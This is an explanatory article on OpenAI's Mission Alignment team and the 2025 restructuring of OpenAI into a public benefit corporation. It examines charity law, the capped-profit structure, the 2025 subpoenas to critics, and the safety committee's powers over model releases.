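# OpenAI's Mission Alignment team and the company's restructuring into a public benefit corporation

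## What OpenAI's mission meant in law before the restructuring

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. From September 2024 to early 2026, a small Mission Alignment team led by Joshua Achiam explained and promoted that mission to staff and the public. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. Former employees, legal scholars and advocacy groups objected that the company was diluting its mission.

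OpenAI's mission statement had legal force, unlike most companies', because it was also the charitable purpose of the nonprofit that controlled the company. The directors of a charity have to serve its purpose.

### The purpose clause

A US charity states its purpose in the articles (or certificate) of incorporation it files with a state. The version OpenAI filed on April 23, 2020 gives the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and rules out "the private gain of any person". Both phrases appear in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from former OpenAI employees, scholars and nonprofit groups who opposed the restructuring.

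The founders' certificate of December 8, 2015 was worded differently. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit sent to California's registry of charities, includes a copy. The certificate gives the specific purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", with a promise to seek to open-source the results "when applicable". It does not mention AGI. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its founders had adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. That may be a fair account of what they wanted, but the certificate does not state that mission. It does already contain the ban on private gain, as well as an article that irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to its charitable purposes.

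In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025), the law professor Kevin Frazier describes the effect of such a filing as close to a contract. He writes that OpenAI received the benefits of nonprofit status, such as tax exemption, and in return took on an obligation to California and Delaware to pursue a specific mission.

### Ensuring a good outcome and building AGI

The purpose clause concerns the outcome of AGI and leaves open who builds it. In the OpenAI Charter, the 2018 principles by which the company says it carries out the mission, OpenAI says it will attempt to build safe AGI directly, but will "also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to achieve the same result. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and OpenAI's president, said on a podcast in April 2019, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." He said the goal was to make sure that AGI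 goes well for the world.

If OpenAI's mission is a good outcome for humanity, rather than building AGI itself, then making OpenAI faster or richer does not always serve it, and OpenAI may sometimes serve it best by standing aside. The Charter covers one such case. OpenAI writes there that it fears a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions", and it commits to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The commitment is unusual for a company, but it is loose, because OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named nobody outside the company to judge whether a rival qualifies. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave the commitment out.

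OpenAI has not always distinguished between ensuring that AGI benefits humanity and building it. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020) describes the mission as "the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity". The Charter also argues for building, saying that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to have any effect because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. A defender of the company can reasonably say that building AGI is the main way to achieve the mission, and that raising money to build it therefore serves the mission. *Not for Private Gain* accepts that building AGI is one way to pursue the purpose, and insists only that the wish to build must give way where the two conflict.

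Brockman's remark could matter in court. According to Frazier, case law in both states lets judges consider evidence outside the articles when deciding whether an organization has kept to its purpose. But *Not for Private Gain* says that Delaware courts follow the plain meaning of the articles and consider outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous.

### How the 2019 structure worked

As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors. By 2019 it expected to need billions for computing power and staff, but a nonprofit has no shares to sell. In March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that could take investors' money while the nonprofit kept control. It called the partnership a "capped-profit" company.

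The nonprofit was the general partner, the party that runs a limited partnership. Investors and employees were limited partners, who held a financial stake but did not manage the business. The nonprofit's board therefore governed the whole enterprise. Everyone who took a stake signed an agreement that the partnership's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of that stake. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the top of the paperwork. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the agreement for an affiliated company, opens with similar language. It states that the duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that the company might never make one.

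OpenAI capped investors' returns at a multiple it negotiated with each investor in advance. The cap was 100 times the investment for the first round, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above the cap went to the nonprofit.

Suppose an investor puts $10 million into the first round, the sum TechCrunch used when it reported the news. The cap is then 100 × $10 million = $1 billion. If the stake returns $600 million, the investor keeps all of it and the nonprofit receives nothing from that stake. If the stake returns $1.5 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit receives the other $500 million. Under a hypothetical cap of 20 times, the same $1.5 billion would split into $200 million for the investor and $1.3 billion for the nonprofit.

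A 100-fold cap thus has no effect until the company has succeeded enormously. OpenAI's answer was that it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it owed its investors if it built AGI, and that the surplus would belong to a charity. The cap also had a safety rationale. According to OpenAI's February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a limit on returns removes the incentive to "capture value without bound" and to risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous in the attempt. It is less clear how tight the limit stayed. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects press reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the increase compounded, a cap would double in about four years.

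OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including any decision about payouts. At the launch, three of the eight directors worked for the company.

OpenAI later described the board as "majority independent", but in its tax return for 2020 it counted four of the eight voting directors as independent, which is half. The tax form has its own test of independence, which differs from a rule about stakes in the partnership. The return also lists $200,000 in compensation for Shivon Zilis, one of the five outside directors, which may explain why OpenAI counted only four as independent.

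### The safeguards Altman named

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a subcommittee of the US Senate that this structure kept the company focused on its long-term mission. Not for Private Gain groups the features that Altman named under five headings:

1. A nonprofit, which is a public charity, fully controls the for-profit business.
2. Each director has a legal duty to further the mission, and the principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI's investors.
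3. A majority of the board is independent, and independent directors hold no equity in OpenAI.
4. Binding legal commitments cap the profits of investors and employees, and the nonprofit keeps the rest.
5. The nonprofit governs AGI technology, if OpenAI creates it.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a key investor, had a counterpart to the fifth, giving Microsoft no right to AGI technologies. The letter adds the stop-and-assist commitment to Altman's five.

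Some of these safeguards were stronger than others. The profit caps were terms in contracts with investors, and the stop-and-assist commitment was a published promise. OpenAI reserved the right in its 2019 announcement to update its arrangements "as the world changes". But the directors' duty came from the general law of charities, so OpenAI could not remove it by agreement with its investors.

### What a charity's directors owe, and who can hold them to it

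A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest rather than one's own. The directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders. A charity's directors owe it to the charitable purpose, on behalf of the people that purpose is meant to benefit. The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), on which Not for Private Gain builds much of its argument. The court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". A decision that clearly threatens the purpose lies outside the corporation's powers and does not bind it, even if directors with no personal interest approved it.

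This meant that OpenAI's board could consider investors' wishes, since the company needed their money, but only as far as meeting them advanced the mission. The board had no duty to make the business profitable.

Humanity cannot sue to enforce the duty, so state officials do so on its behalf. For OpenAI, these are the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it holds its charitable assets. California law gives its attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and ensuring that they comply with their articles.

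Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought a private suit against Altman and Brockman for breach of charitable trust. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the federal judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not decide whether the two had abandoned OpenAI's founding mission.

Frazier doubts that state attorneys general still have the resources and political will for this work, and would prefer a federal charter for the laboratories that develop AGI. Not for Private Gain lists reported lapses by OpenAI while the duty was in force, including safety testing that the company rushed to meet a product schedule. It anticipates the objection that these lapses show the structure was ineffective, and replies that the remedy for a breach is to enforce the commitment, not to remove it. That seems right as a matter of law, but a duty that nobody enforces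 gives the public little protection.

### How a public benefit corporation differs

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC is a for-profit corporation that names one or more public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. Section 365 requires its directors to balance three things: the financial interests of the stockholders, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named public benefit. The section does not rank the three, so a PBC's directors may give up some of the public benefit for profit, or the reverse, whereas a charity's directors must put its purpose first.

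The same section makes that choice hard to challenge. Directors satisfy their duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to members of the public because of the public benefit.

Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit with other interests, and section 367 sets a minimum holding. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Not for Private Gain put OpenAI's value at $300 billion in April 2025, and 2 percent of a private company worth that much is $6 billion. The letter predicts that shareholders with such large holdings would sue for more profit, not more public benefit. That is likely for ordinary investors, but a charity with a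 large enough holding could sue for more public benefit.

OpenAI knew about PBCs in 2019 but chose a different structure. Brockman explained on an internet forum that OpenAI had needed to "custom-write rules" on the duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. PBC status doesn't include these rules by default, but a company can add them, so the default law is only a starting point for judging a particular PBC. Because OpenAI had published few details of its revised plan, Not for Private Gain (2025) assessed it under the default rules in a follow-up letter that May. The final terms differ from those rules in at least one way. Under a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the PBC's board may consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

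### Three questions to ask about mission dilution

People who say that OpenAI has diluted its mission may mean the mission's wording, the legal duty to serve it, or the people responsible for upholding it and their powers. Any of these can change without the others.

OpenAI shortened the mission description in its tax returns but left the purpose clause in its articles unchanged. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the descriptions in the nonprofit's returns from 2016 to 2024. In the 2022 return, OpenAI wrote of AI that "safely benefits humanity" and called itself unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. In the 2024 return, it cut the description to one sentence that mentions neither safety nor financial return. The edit matters because the tax authority can use this description to judge whether a charity deserves its exemption. But the remaining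 sentence is almost word for word the purpose in the 2020 articles.

A company can keep the wording of its mission while its directors' legal duty to pursue it weakens. If a charity's articles state the aim "benefits all of humanity", its directors must put that aim first. Under the default rules for a public benefit corporation, the same phrase in the certificate is only one of three interests that directors must balance. Whether the duty changed depends on what directors may weigh against the mission and who can take them to court.

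OpenAI can put fewer people, less computing power or less authority behind its mission without any change to the mission's text or the law. Not for Private Gain cites a report that the company broke a promise to give 20 percent of its computing resources to the team responsible for AGI's safety. The reported breach happened under the old structure, when the purpose clause and the directors' duty were both intact. OpenAI could also create or disband the Mission Alignment team without amending its articles.

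## What the Mission Alignment team was for, and what it could not do

Sam Altman announced the new role of Head of Mission Alignment on September 25, 2024, in a note to staff that he also posted on social media. The note was mainly about departures. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told him that morning that she was leaving, and two senior researchers, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, were going too. Altman named several replacements and gave the new role to Joshua Achiam, who would report directly to him. Achiam would work "across the company to ensure that we get all pieces (and culture) right" so that OpenAI could succeed at its mission.

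Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit board's control of its business. *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (Hu and Cai, 2024) cited unnamed people familiar with the plan, who said that the nonprofit would keep a minority stake in a new for-profit benefit corporation, that Altman would receive equity for the first time, and that the company wanted to remove the cap on investors' returns. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plans to End Nonprofit Board's Control, Reuters Says* (2024) relayed the story that afternoon. The plan would have ended two of the safeguards that Altman had described to the Senate sixteen months earlier, nonprofit control and capped profits. OpenAI later revised the plan so that the nonprofit kept control.

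OpenAI was also losing safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, had recently said that half of them had left within months (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*). Altman may have created the role to reassure people while the company prepared to loosen its legal ties to the mission. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits an ordinary reshuffle in which he filled several posts at once.

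### A support function

Altman's description was broad. Making sure that "all pieces" are right could include reviewing product launches, contracts or the restructuring itself. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, which reports the team's closure in early 2026, quotes OpenAI's later and much more modest description of the team as "a support function" that explained the mission and AI's effects to staff and outsiders. OpenAI had a reason at that point to make the team sound minor, but the description matches what the team is known to have done.

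OpenAI (2025) posted a biography of Achiam with the recording of an online event that October. Its description of his job falls somewhere between the two: supporting the company in "defining and evangelizing the mission". "Defining" suggests that he had some say in what the mission means, but only the board could amend its legal wording.

The team had seven employees when OpenAI closed it, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, while Data Phoenix gives six to seven. Achiam had joined OpenAI in 2017 and worked on safety research. He had also produced *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a set of teaching materials on a method of training AI by trial and error. Producing them was perhaps better preparation than his safety research for a job that consisted largely of explaining.

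Most of what is known about the team's work comes from the October 2025 event. The host, Natalie Cone, runs the OpenAI Forum, the company's community of outside experts. She said that Achiam's team had been working with philanthropists, had recently held a gathering for faculty members, and led much of the work that Forum members took part in. Achiam described a "1,000 Nonprofit Jam", a series of events in many cities where charities tried out uses of AI. He also mentioned talks with large philanthropies about where AI could do the most good. He said "we" throughout, which may have meant OpenAI as a whole rather than his team.

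All of this was outreach to the public. There is little record of the team's work inside the company, and that record does not show whether OpenAI's leaders consulted the team before any major decision.

### Telling the team apart from OpenAI's safety groups

The team's name caused confusion from the start. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems behave as intended, but OpenAI used "mission alignment" to mean keeping the company in line with its purpose. Cone used the phrase this way at the October event when she said that OpenAI had simplified its corporate structure "to reinforce our mission alignment".

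Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, at first mistook Achiam for the head of alignment. He apologized a week later in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (Mowshowitz, 2024), noting that both jobs are important but "very different". Some press reports on the team's closure made a similar mistake and gave the team the job description of OpenAI's Alignment research team, which would have led readers to think that the company had closed a technical safety group.

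OpenAI also had people working on technical alignment outside the Mission Alignment team. Its 2026 job posting *Research Program Manager, Alignment* is for someone to help "alignment work scale" and coordinate it across research and engineering. The duties include running events and fellowships, which may resemble Mission Alignment's outreach, but their purpose is to support technical research. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit's board, also described a working alignment team when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, months after Mission Alignment had closed. He said that this team helps train models to "align with human values" and that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

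Two other groups are easy to confuse with Mission Alignment because OpenAI closed both in 2024. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* describes the Superalignment team's task as working out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. The AGI Readiness team studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The table compares the five groups by what they produced and what they could stop.

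| Group | What it produced | What it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Mission Alignment team | Explanations of the mission, events, outreach to nonprofits | Nothing, as far as is known |
| Alignment research team | Research and training methods for models | No known veto over releases |
| Superalignment team (closed 2024) | Research on controlling AI smarter than people | No known veto over releases |
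| AGI Readiness team (closed 2024) | Research and advice on preparing for AGI | No known veto over releases |
| SSC | Decisions on safety standards and releases | The release of a model |

Kolter testified that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models." The committee's authority comes from the board. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said at the October event that committee members sit on the nonprofit's board and so have a fiduciary duty to decide safety questions in whatever way furthers the mission.

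Achiam had no such position. He was an employee, so he did not have the duty that charity law places on directors, and he reported to Altman, the chief executive. If he had thought that a product or a deal damaged the mission, he could have told Altman, who could have ignored him. An adviser with good access can still have a great deal of influence, but only while the person in charge wants the advice.

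### The subpoenas of 2025

OpenAI's treatment of people who opposed its restructuring was the best public test of Achiam's independence. Nathan Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, and co-wrote the *Not for Private Gain* letters to the attorneys general. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) recounts that OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally in August 2025. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

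OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. Calvin made his complaint public on October 10. Goldman (2025) set out both sides in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Calvin wrote that OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Encode had worked on the bill and criticized the restructuring. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics, and said Musk did not fund Encode.

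Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, described a similar demand. He said that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. In posts that appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said he suspected the timing was deliberate and suggested, as one possibility, that the company might have wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general decided.

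Kwon replied for the company that Encode had chosen to support Musk in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding, which he said "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". He added that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in litigation. Part of this defense is reasonable, since Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments, and a party may want to know who is paying for it. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's private messages about a state safety bill to find that out. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, presumed that talk of a conspiracy among OpenAI's critics was mostly a trick, and thought it would be "way worse" if the company believed it.

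Achiam responded on X the same day, in a personal capacity. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He agreed with OpenAI that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but argued that the company could fight Musk with what was already public and had many productive ways to engage on SB 53. He wrote that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", because it has a "duty and a mission to all of humanity".

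Achiam, whose job was to promote the mission, directly criticized the company's conduct on mission grounds in a social media post about subpoenas that OpenAI had served two months earlier. He did not mention any formal way for the team to object. He thought he might be risking his career, which suggests that he did not regard such public criticism as a protected part of his job.

Encode told OpenAI that it would hand over no documents because Musk did not fund it, and Calvin said on October 10 that OpenAI had not replied. Achiam's post seems to have had little effect. OpenAI did not publicly withdraw the subpoenas in response, and it did not visibly punish him. He was still head of Mission Alignment at the end of October and stayed at the company well into 2026, but he had left by August, as Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported.

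### Achiam's case for the restructuring

Less than three weeks after that exchange, Achiam and Kwon appeared together at the OpenAI Forum to explain the restructuring, which OpenAI had completed that week. Achiam supported it without reservation. He called the old structure a beautiful and idealistic design that had turned out "creakier than any of us had anticipated", because its trade-offs kept producing unforeseen problems. He argued that the new one was "at least equivalently good" for the mission and far easier to work with.

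Achiam's reasons were that the nonprofit still governed the for-profit company, that the SSC could consider only the mission when it decided what to release, and that the restructuring would bring in more capital for computing power. He acknowledged that the SSC's role carried over from the old structure. He said OpenAI's safety teams needed computing power for their experiments as much as anyone did.

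The argument he seemed to care about most was about timing. "Great things can start happening much sooner," he said. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would have waited years for large sums. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, held a stake worth about $130 billion from the start and had made an initial commitment of $25 billion.

These are serious points. The one about timing is the strongest, because a charity that receives its money only after AGI arrives cannot help anyone prepare for it. But the points mostly concern what the nonprofit would own and how soon it could spend the money. Critics of the restructuring were more worried about what the directors of the business would owe to the mission when it conflicted with profit. Achiam's answer to that question covered safety decisions, where the mission still came first, but mostly didn't address the company's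 other decisions.

When Kwon was asked how state regulators had improved the structure, he said their main contribution was feedback on continuing the nonprofit's governance of the company and making it sufficiently independent. The attorneys general could have gone to court to block the plan, while Achiam's team could explain the result to staff and the public, as Achiam was doing at the Forum.

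### Two assessments of Achiam

Because the team had so little formal power, much depended on the judgment of its leader, Achiam. Mowshowitz examined that judgment in October 2024, after wrongly suggesting that Achiam thought the danger from misaligned AGI was not real. After reading many more of Achiam's statements, Mowshowitz concluded that Achiam clearly believed in the risk and had worked to reduce it. Achiam checked a draft of the analysis for major errors.

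Mowshowitz still disagreed with Achiam about the size of the risk. Achiam had put the chance that misaligned AGI would kill everyone by 2032 at about one in a million. Mowshowitz replied that nobody could be that sure of their own model of the future, although he found the figure less strange once Achiam clarified how narrow the claim was. He also objected to Achiam's remark that people who put such risks at around 5 percent were not thinking clearly. In 2021 Achiam had argued that the best safety practices of other industries would be enough for AI. Mowshowitz considered them necessary but far from sufficient, though he thought someone who strongly believed in them would be valuable at OpenAI, given what else was happening there.

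His main worry about Achiam in the role was that these views might shut out "those with the most important and strongest concerns". The subpoena dispute is some evidence against this, because Achiam sided with outside critics at possible risk to himself. The evidence is limited because he defended their right to criticize the company but did not endorse their criticism.

Achiam's views on risk probably also affected how he understood the mission. If catastrophe is very unlikely, "benefits all of humanity" becomes largely a question of who gets the benefits and who decides. At the Forum event he spoke at length about clean water, electricity and roads for people who might otherwise not benefit from AI, and about the many people whose trust OpenAI would have to earn. That is a legitimate reading of the mission, but someone else in the job might have spent the time on what could go wrong.

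Achiam testified for OpenAI in *Musk v. Altman* on May 13, 2026. By then he was the company's "chief futurist", a role he called "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI". Miller (2026) counts him among several witnesses who disputed Musk's claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments.

Achiam's best-known testimony was about a staff meeting in February 2018, when Musk was leaving the board. Musk told the 50 or 60 people present that he wanted to move faster toward AGI than OpenAI was. Achiam, then a junior safety researcher, told him that a race would be unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." Musk testified that he had never called anyone a jackass but might have said "don't be a jackass". The story suggests that Achiam was willing to challenge powerful people over safety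 long before speaking for the mission became his job.

Achiam also told the jury that OpenAI was deeply committed to safety and, in his view, irretrievably dedicated to its mission, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Musk's lawyers cross-examined him briefly and asked about money. Piedmont Exedra reports that he valued his equity at more than $10 million, while Lopatto and Field write that he held millions of dollars in shares and had sold others for more than $10 million.

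A financial stake does not make his testimony false, and OpenAI has long paid its staff partly in equity. But the 2019 rule barred only directors with a stake from certain votes, and no similar rule covered the head of Mission Alignment, who had no vote.

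## What the restructuring changed, and the argument that it weakened the mission

OpenAI announced three versions of its restructuring in ten months. The first would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The second kept that control but dropped the caps on investors' returns, and the final version added conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated.

### From the December plan to the October outcome

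On December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a plan for a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors wanted conventional equity at the scale of funding it now needed, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" and worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the PBC too much leeway to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

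On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the decision followed talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. OpenAI would also remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". That reasoning is incomplete, because a cap of up to 100 times an investment costs investors very little if competition keeps returns modest. So either investors still thought enormous returns were possible, or the unfamiliar terms put them off.

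SoftBank had invested $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* quotes SoftBank's finance chief as saying of the revision that "nothing has really changed" from the company's perspective.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The table draws on the comparisons in the coalition's May letter and in Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), published that November.

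| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 revision | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission before profit | Yes | No | Not by default | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit control | Full management control | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Kept, with few details | Appoints and can remove PBC directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Attorney general oversight | Whole enterprise, through the nonprofit | Not the business | Only as far as the nonprofit's own powers | The nonprofit's powers, plus the agreed conditions |
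| Governance of AGI | Nonprofit | Not the nonprofit by default | Not the nonprofit by default | No separate right for the nonprofit |
| Stop-and-assist | In the Charter | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | In the Charter, but not in the PBC's certificate |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Shares, reportedly about $30 billion | A large shareholding, size undecided | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

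Microsoft received roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also has a warrant, which is a right to receive shares later. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive those shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17 percent a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would get.

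If OpenAI is moderately successful, the Foundation has a larger share than the nonprofit would have had before, but it has given up its claim to everything above the caps if the company becomes extremely rich. Outsiders can't calculate whether this exchange was fair without the terms of the warrant and the old caps. Not for Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and might bias decisions about releasing models. OpenAI's description suggests that the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years. If so, the concern is weaker, because reaching the target early would earn nothing extra.

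### The case against the restructuring, and OpenAI's reply

Ten former OpenAI employees, including Page Hedley, Daniel Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, signed the April 2025 letter from Not for Private Gain. The economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, all Nobel laureates, also signed. Earlier that month, a group of former employees had asked the court in *Musk v. Altman* to accept a brief opposing OpenAI's attempt to have the case dismissed.

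OpenAI made its fullest defense in a May 15 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), responds to a different coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, but it addresses many of the same arguments. It quotes the former employees' brief, which had called nonprofit control "a crucial part" of OpenAI's strategy, as evidence that the 2019 structure was sound.

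Not for Private Gain argues from the purpose clause that, since building AGI is not OpenAI's purpose, a competitive advantage cannot by itself justify the restructuring. OpenAI replied that it needed capital to stay at the frontier, as its Charter requires. GPT-3, which it released in 2020, had needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 two years earlier. Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025 and Meta up to $65 billion, and OpenAI's rivals could offer investors and staff ordinary equity. OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because of its structure. Obsolete found this hard to reconcile with a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, though a round can attract more money than a company seeks even when many investors decline to join.

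The April letter had already addressed the argument about competition. It pointed out that OpenAI was assuming humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI first, even though its main difference from its rivals was the legal duty it proposed to give up. It added that OpenAI could help the United States compete with China by offering its staff, computing power and technology to another American developer. This is a strong answer to the December plan, but it is less persuasive against a plan that keeps part of the duty, because OpenAI can then argue that it still differs from its rivals.

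The letter also argues that no sum of money could serve the nonprofit's purpose as well as control of a leading AI developer. It compares the plan to a hypothetical charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good causes. OpenAI answered that the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced in history. But the nonprofit would mostly exchange one financial interest for another, and the December plan did not set a price for the control it would lose. Improving schools and hospitals would be welcome, but it would not ensure that AGI benefits humanity.

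The May revision partly answered this objection, because the nonprofit would no longer give up all control. It also supported the coalition's April argument that OpenAI had not shown why simplifying its shares required ending nonprofit control, since OpenAI now proposed to simplify them without ending it.

The argument's remaining premise is that a standard PBC owes the public no enforceable duty. OpenAI answered in a letter that the nonprofit could appoint the PBC's directors, remove them at any time for any reason, and veto changes to the mission. It also acknowledged in the letter that those directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

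In its May letter, the Not for Private Gain coalition argues that the power to fire directors would not solve the problem. If the nonprofit fired a director for concluding that the duty to balance required putting profit first in some decision, the replacement would have the same duty and face the same facts, so might have to make the same choice. The coalition asked for a clause in the PBC's certificate that put the mission first in everything. The October terms include such a clause only for safety and security.

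OpenAI's letter also suggested that the company's critics were echoing the arguments of competitors such as Musk. Not for Private Gain told Obsolete that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from Musk or any other competitor.

### What the attorneys general secured

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the resulting commitments. California set out nearly the same terms in a signed memorandum of understanding. Both states agreed, on these conditions, not to object to the deal.

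The Foundation's control of the PBC depends on its Class N shares. According to the memorandum with the California Attorney General, as long as the Foundation holds these shares, its board alone can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create other shares that can elect directors. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the mission. That gives the state time to go to court, but the memorandum does not expressly give it a veto.

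The Foundation's board may also give up its Class N shares. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote of shareholders, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not for Private Gain's description of the PBC's certificate. If the Foundation voted its 26 percent against a removal, about nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to support it. That proportion would fall if new share issues shrank the Foundation's stake.

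On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The SSC stays a committee of the Foundation, and its chair cannot sit on the PBC's board. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Under the memorandum, a contract is also to give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

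The public cannot judge how far these powers reach because OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the SSC's authority, and has not explained how it interprets "safety and security".

### Two decisions under the new duty

Suppose OpenAI has a model ready to sell, its tests raise doubts about misuse, and a three-month delay would cost billions in revenue. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the lost revenue against the risk. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to, so their duty in this case is close to what it was before the restructuring. If they tried to release the model anyway, the SSC could stop them.

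The rule excludes profit as a reason, but the mission is broad enough that directors could still use it to argue for a profitable choice. A director could claim, without mentioning shareholders, that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead and so harm humanity.

If a state legislature proposed mandatory outside testing of advanced models, OpenAI would have to decide whether to lobby against the bill. The mission-only rule does not mention lobbying. A lawyer could argue that a safety bill is a "safety and security issue", since the memorandum does not give a complete list of such issues. But the memorandum describes the SSC's work in terms of developing and deploying models. If the rule covers only that work, directors may weigh the cost of compliance to shareholders, as any PBC's directors may. The same would apply to litigation, including tactics such as the 2025 subpoenas to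 critics.

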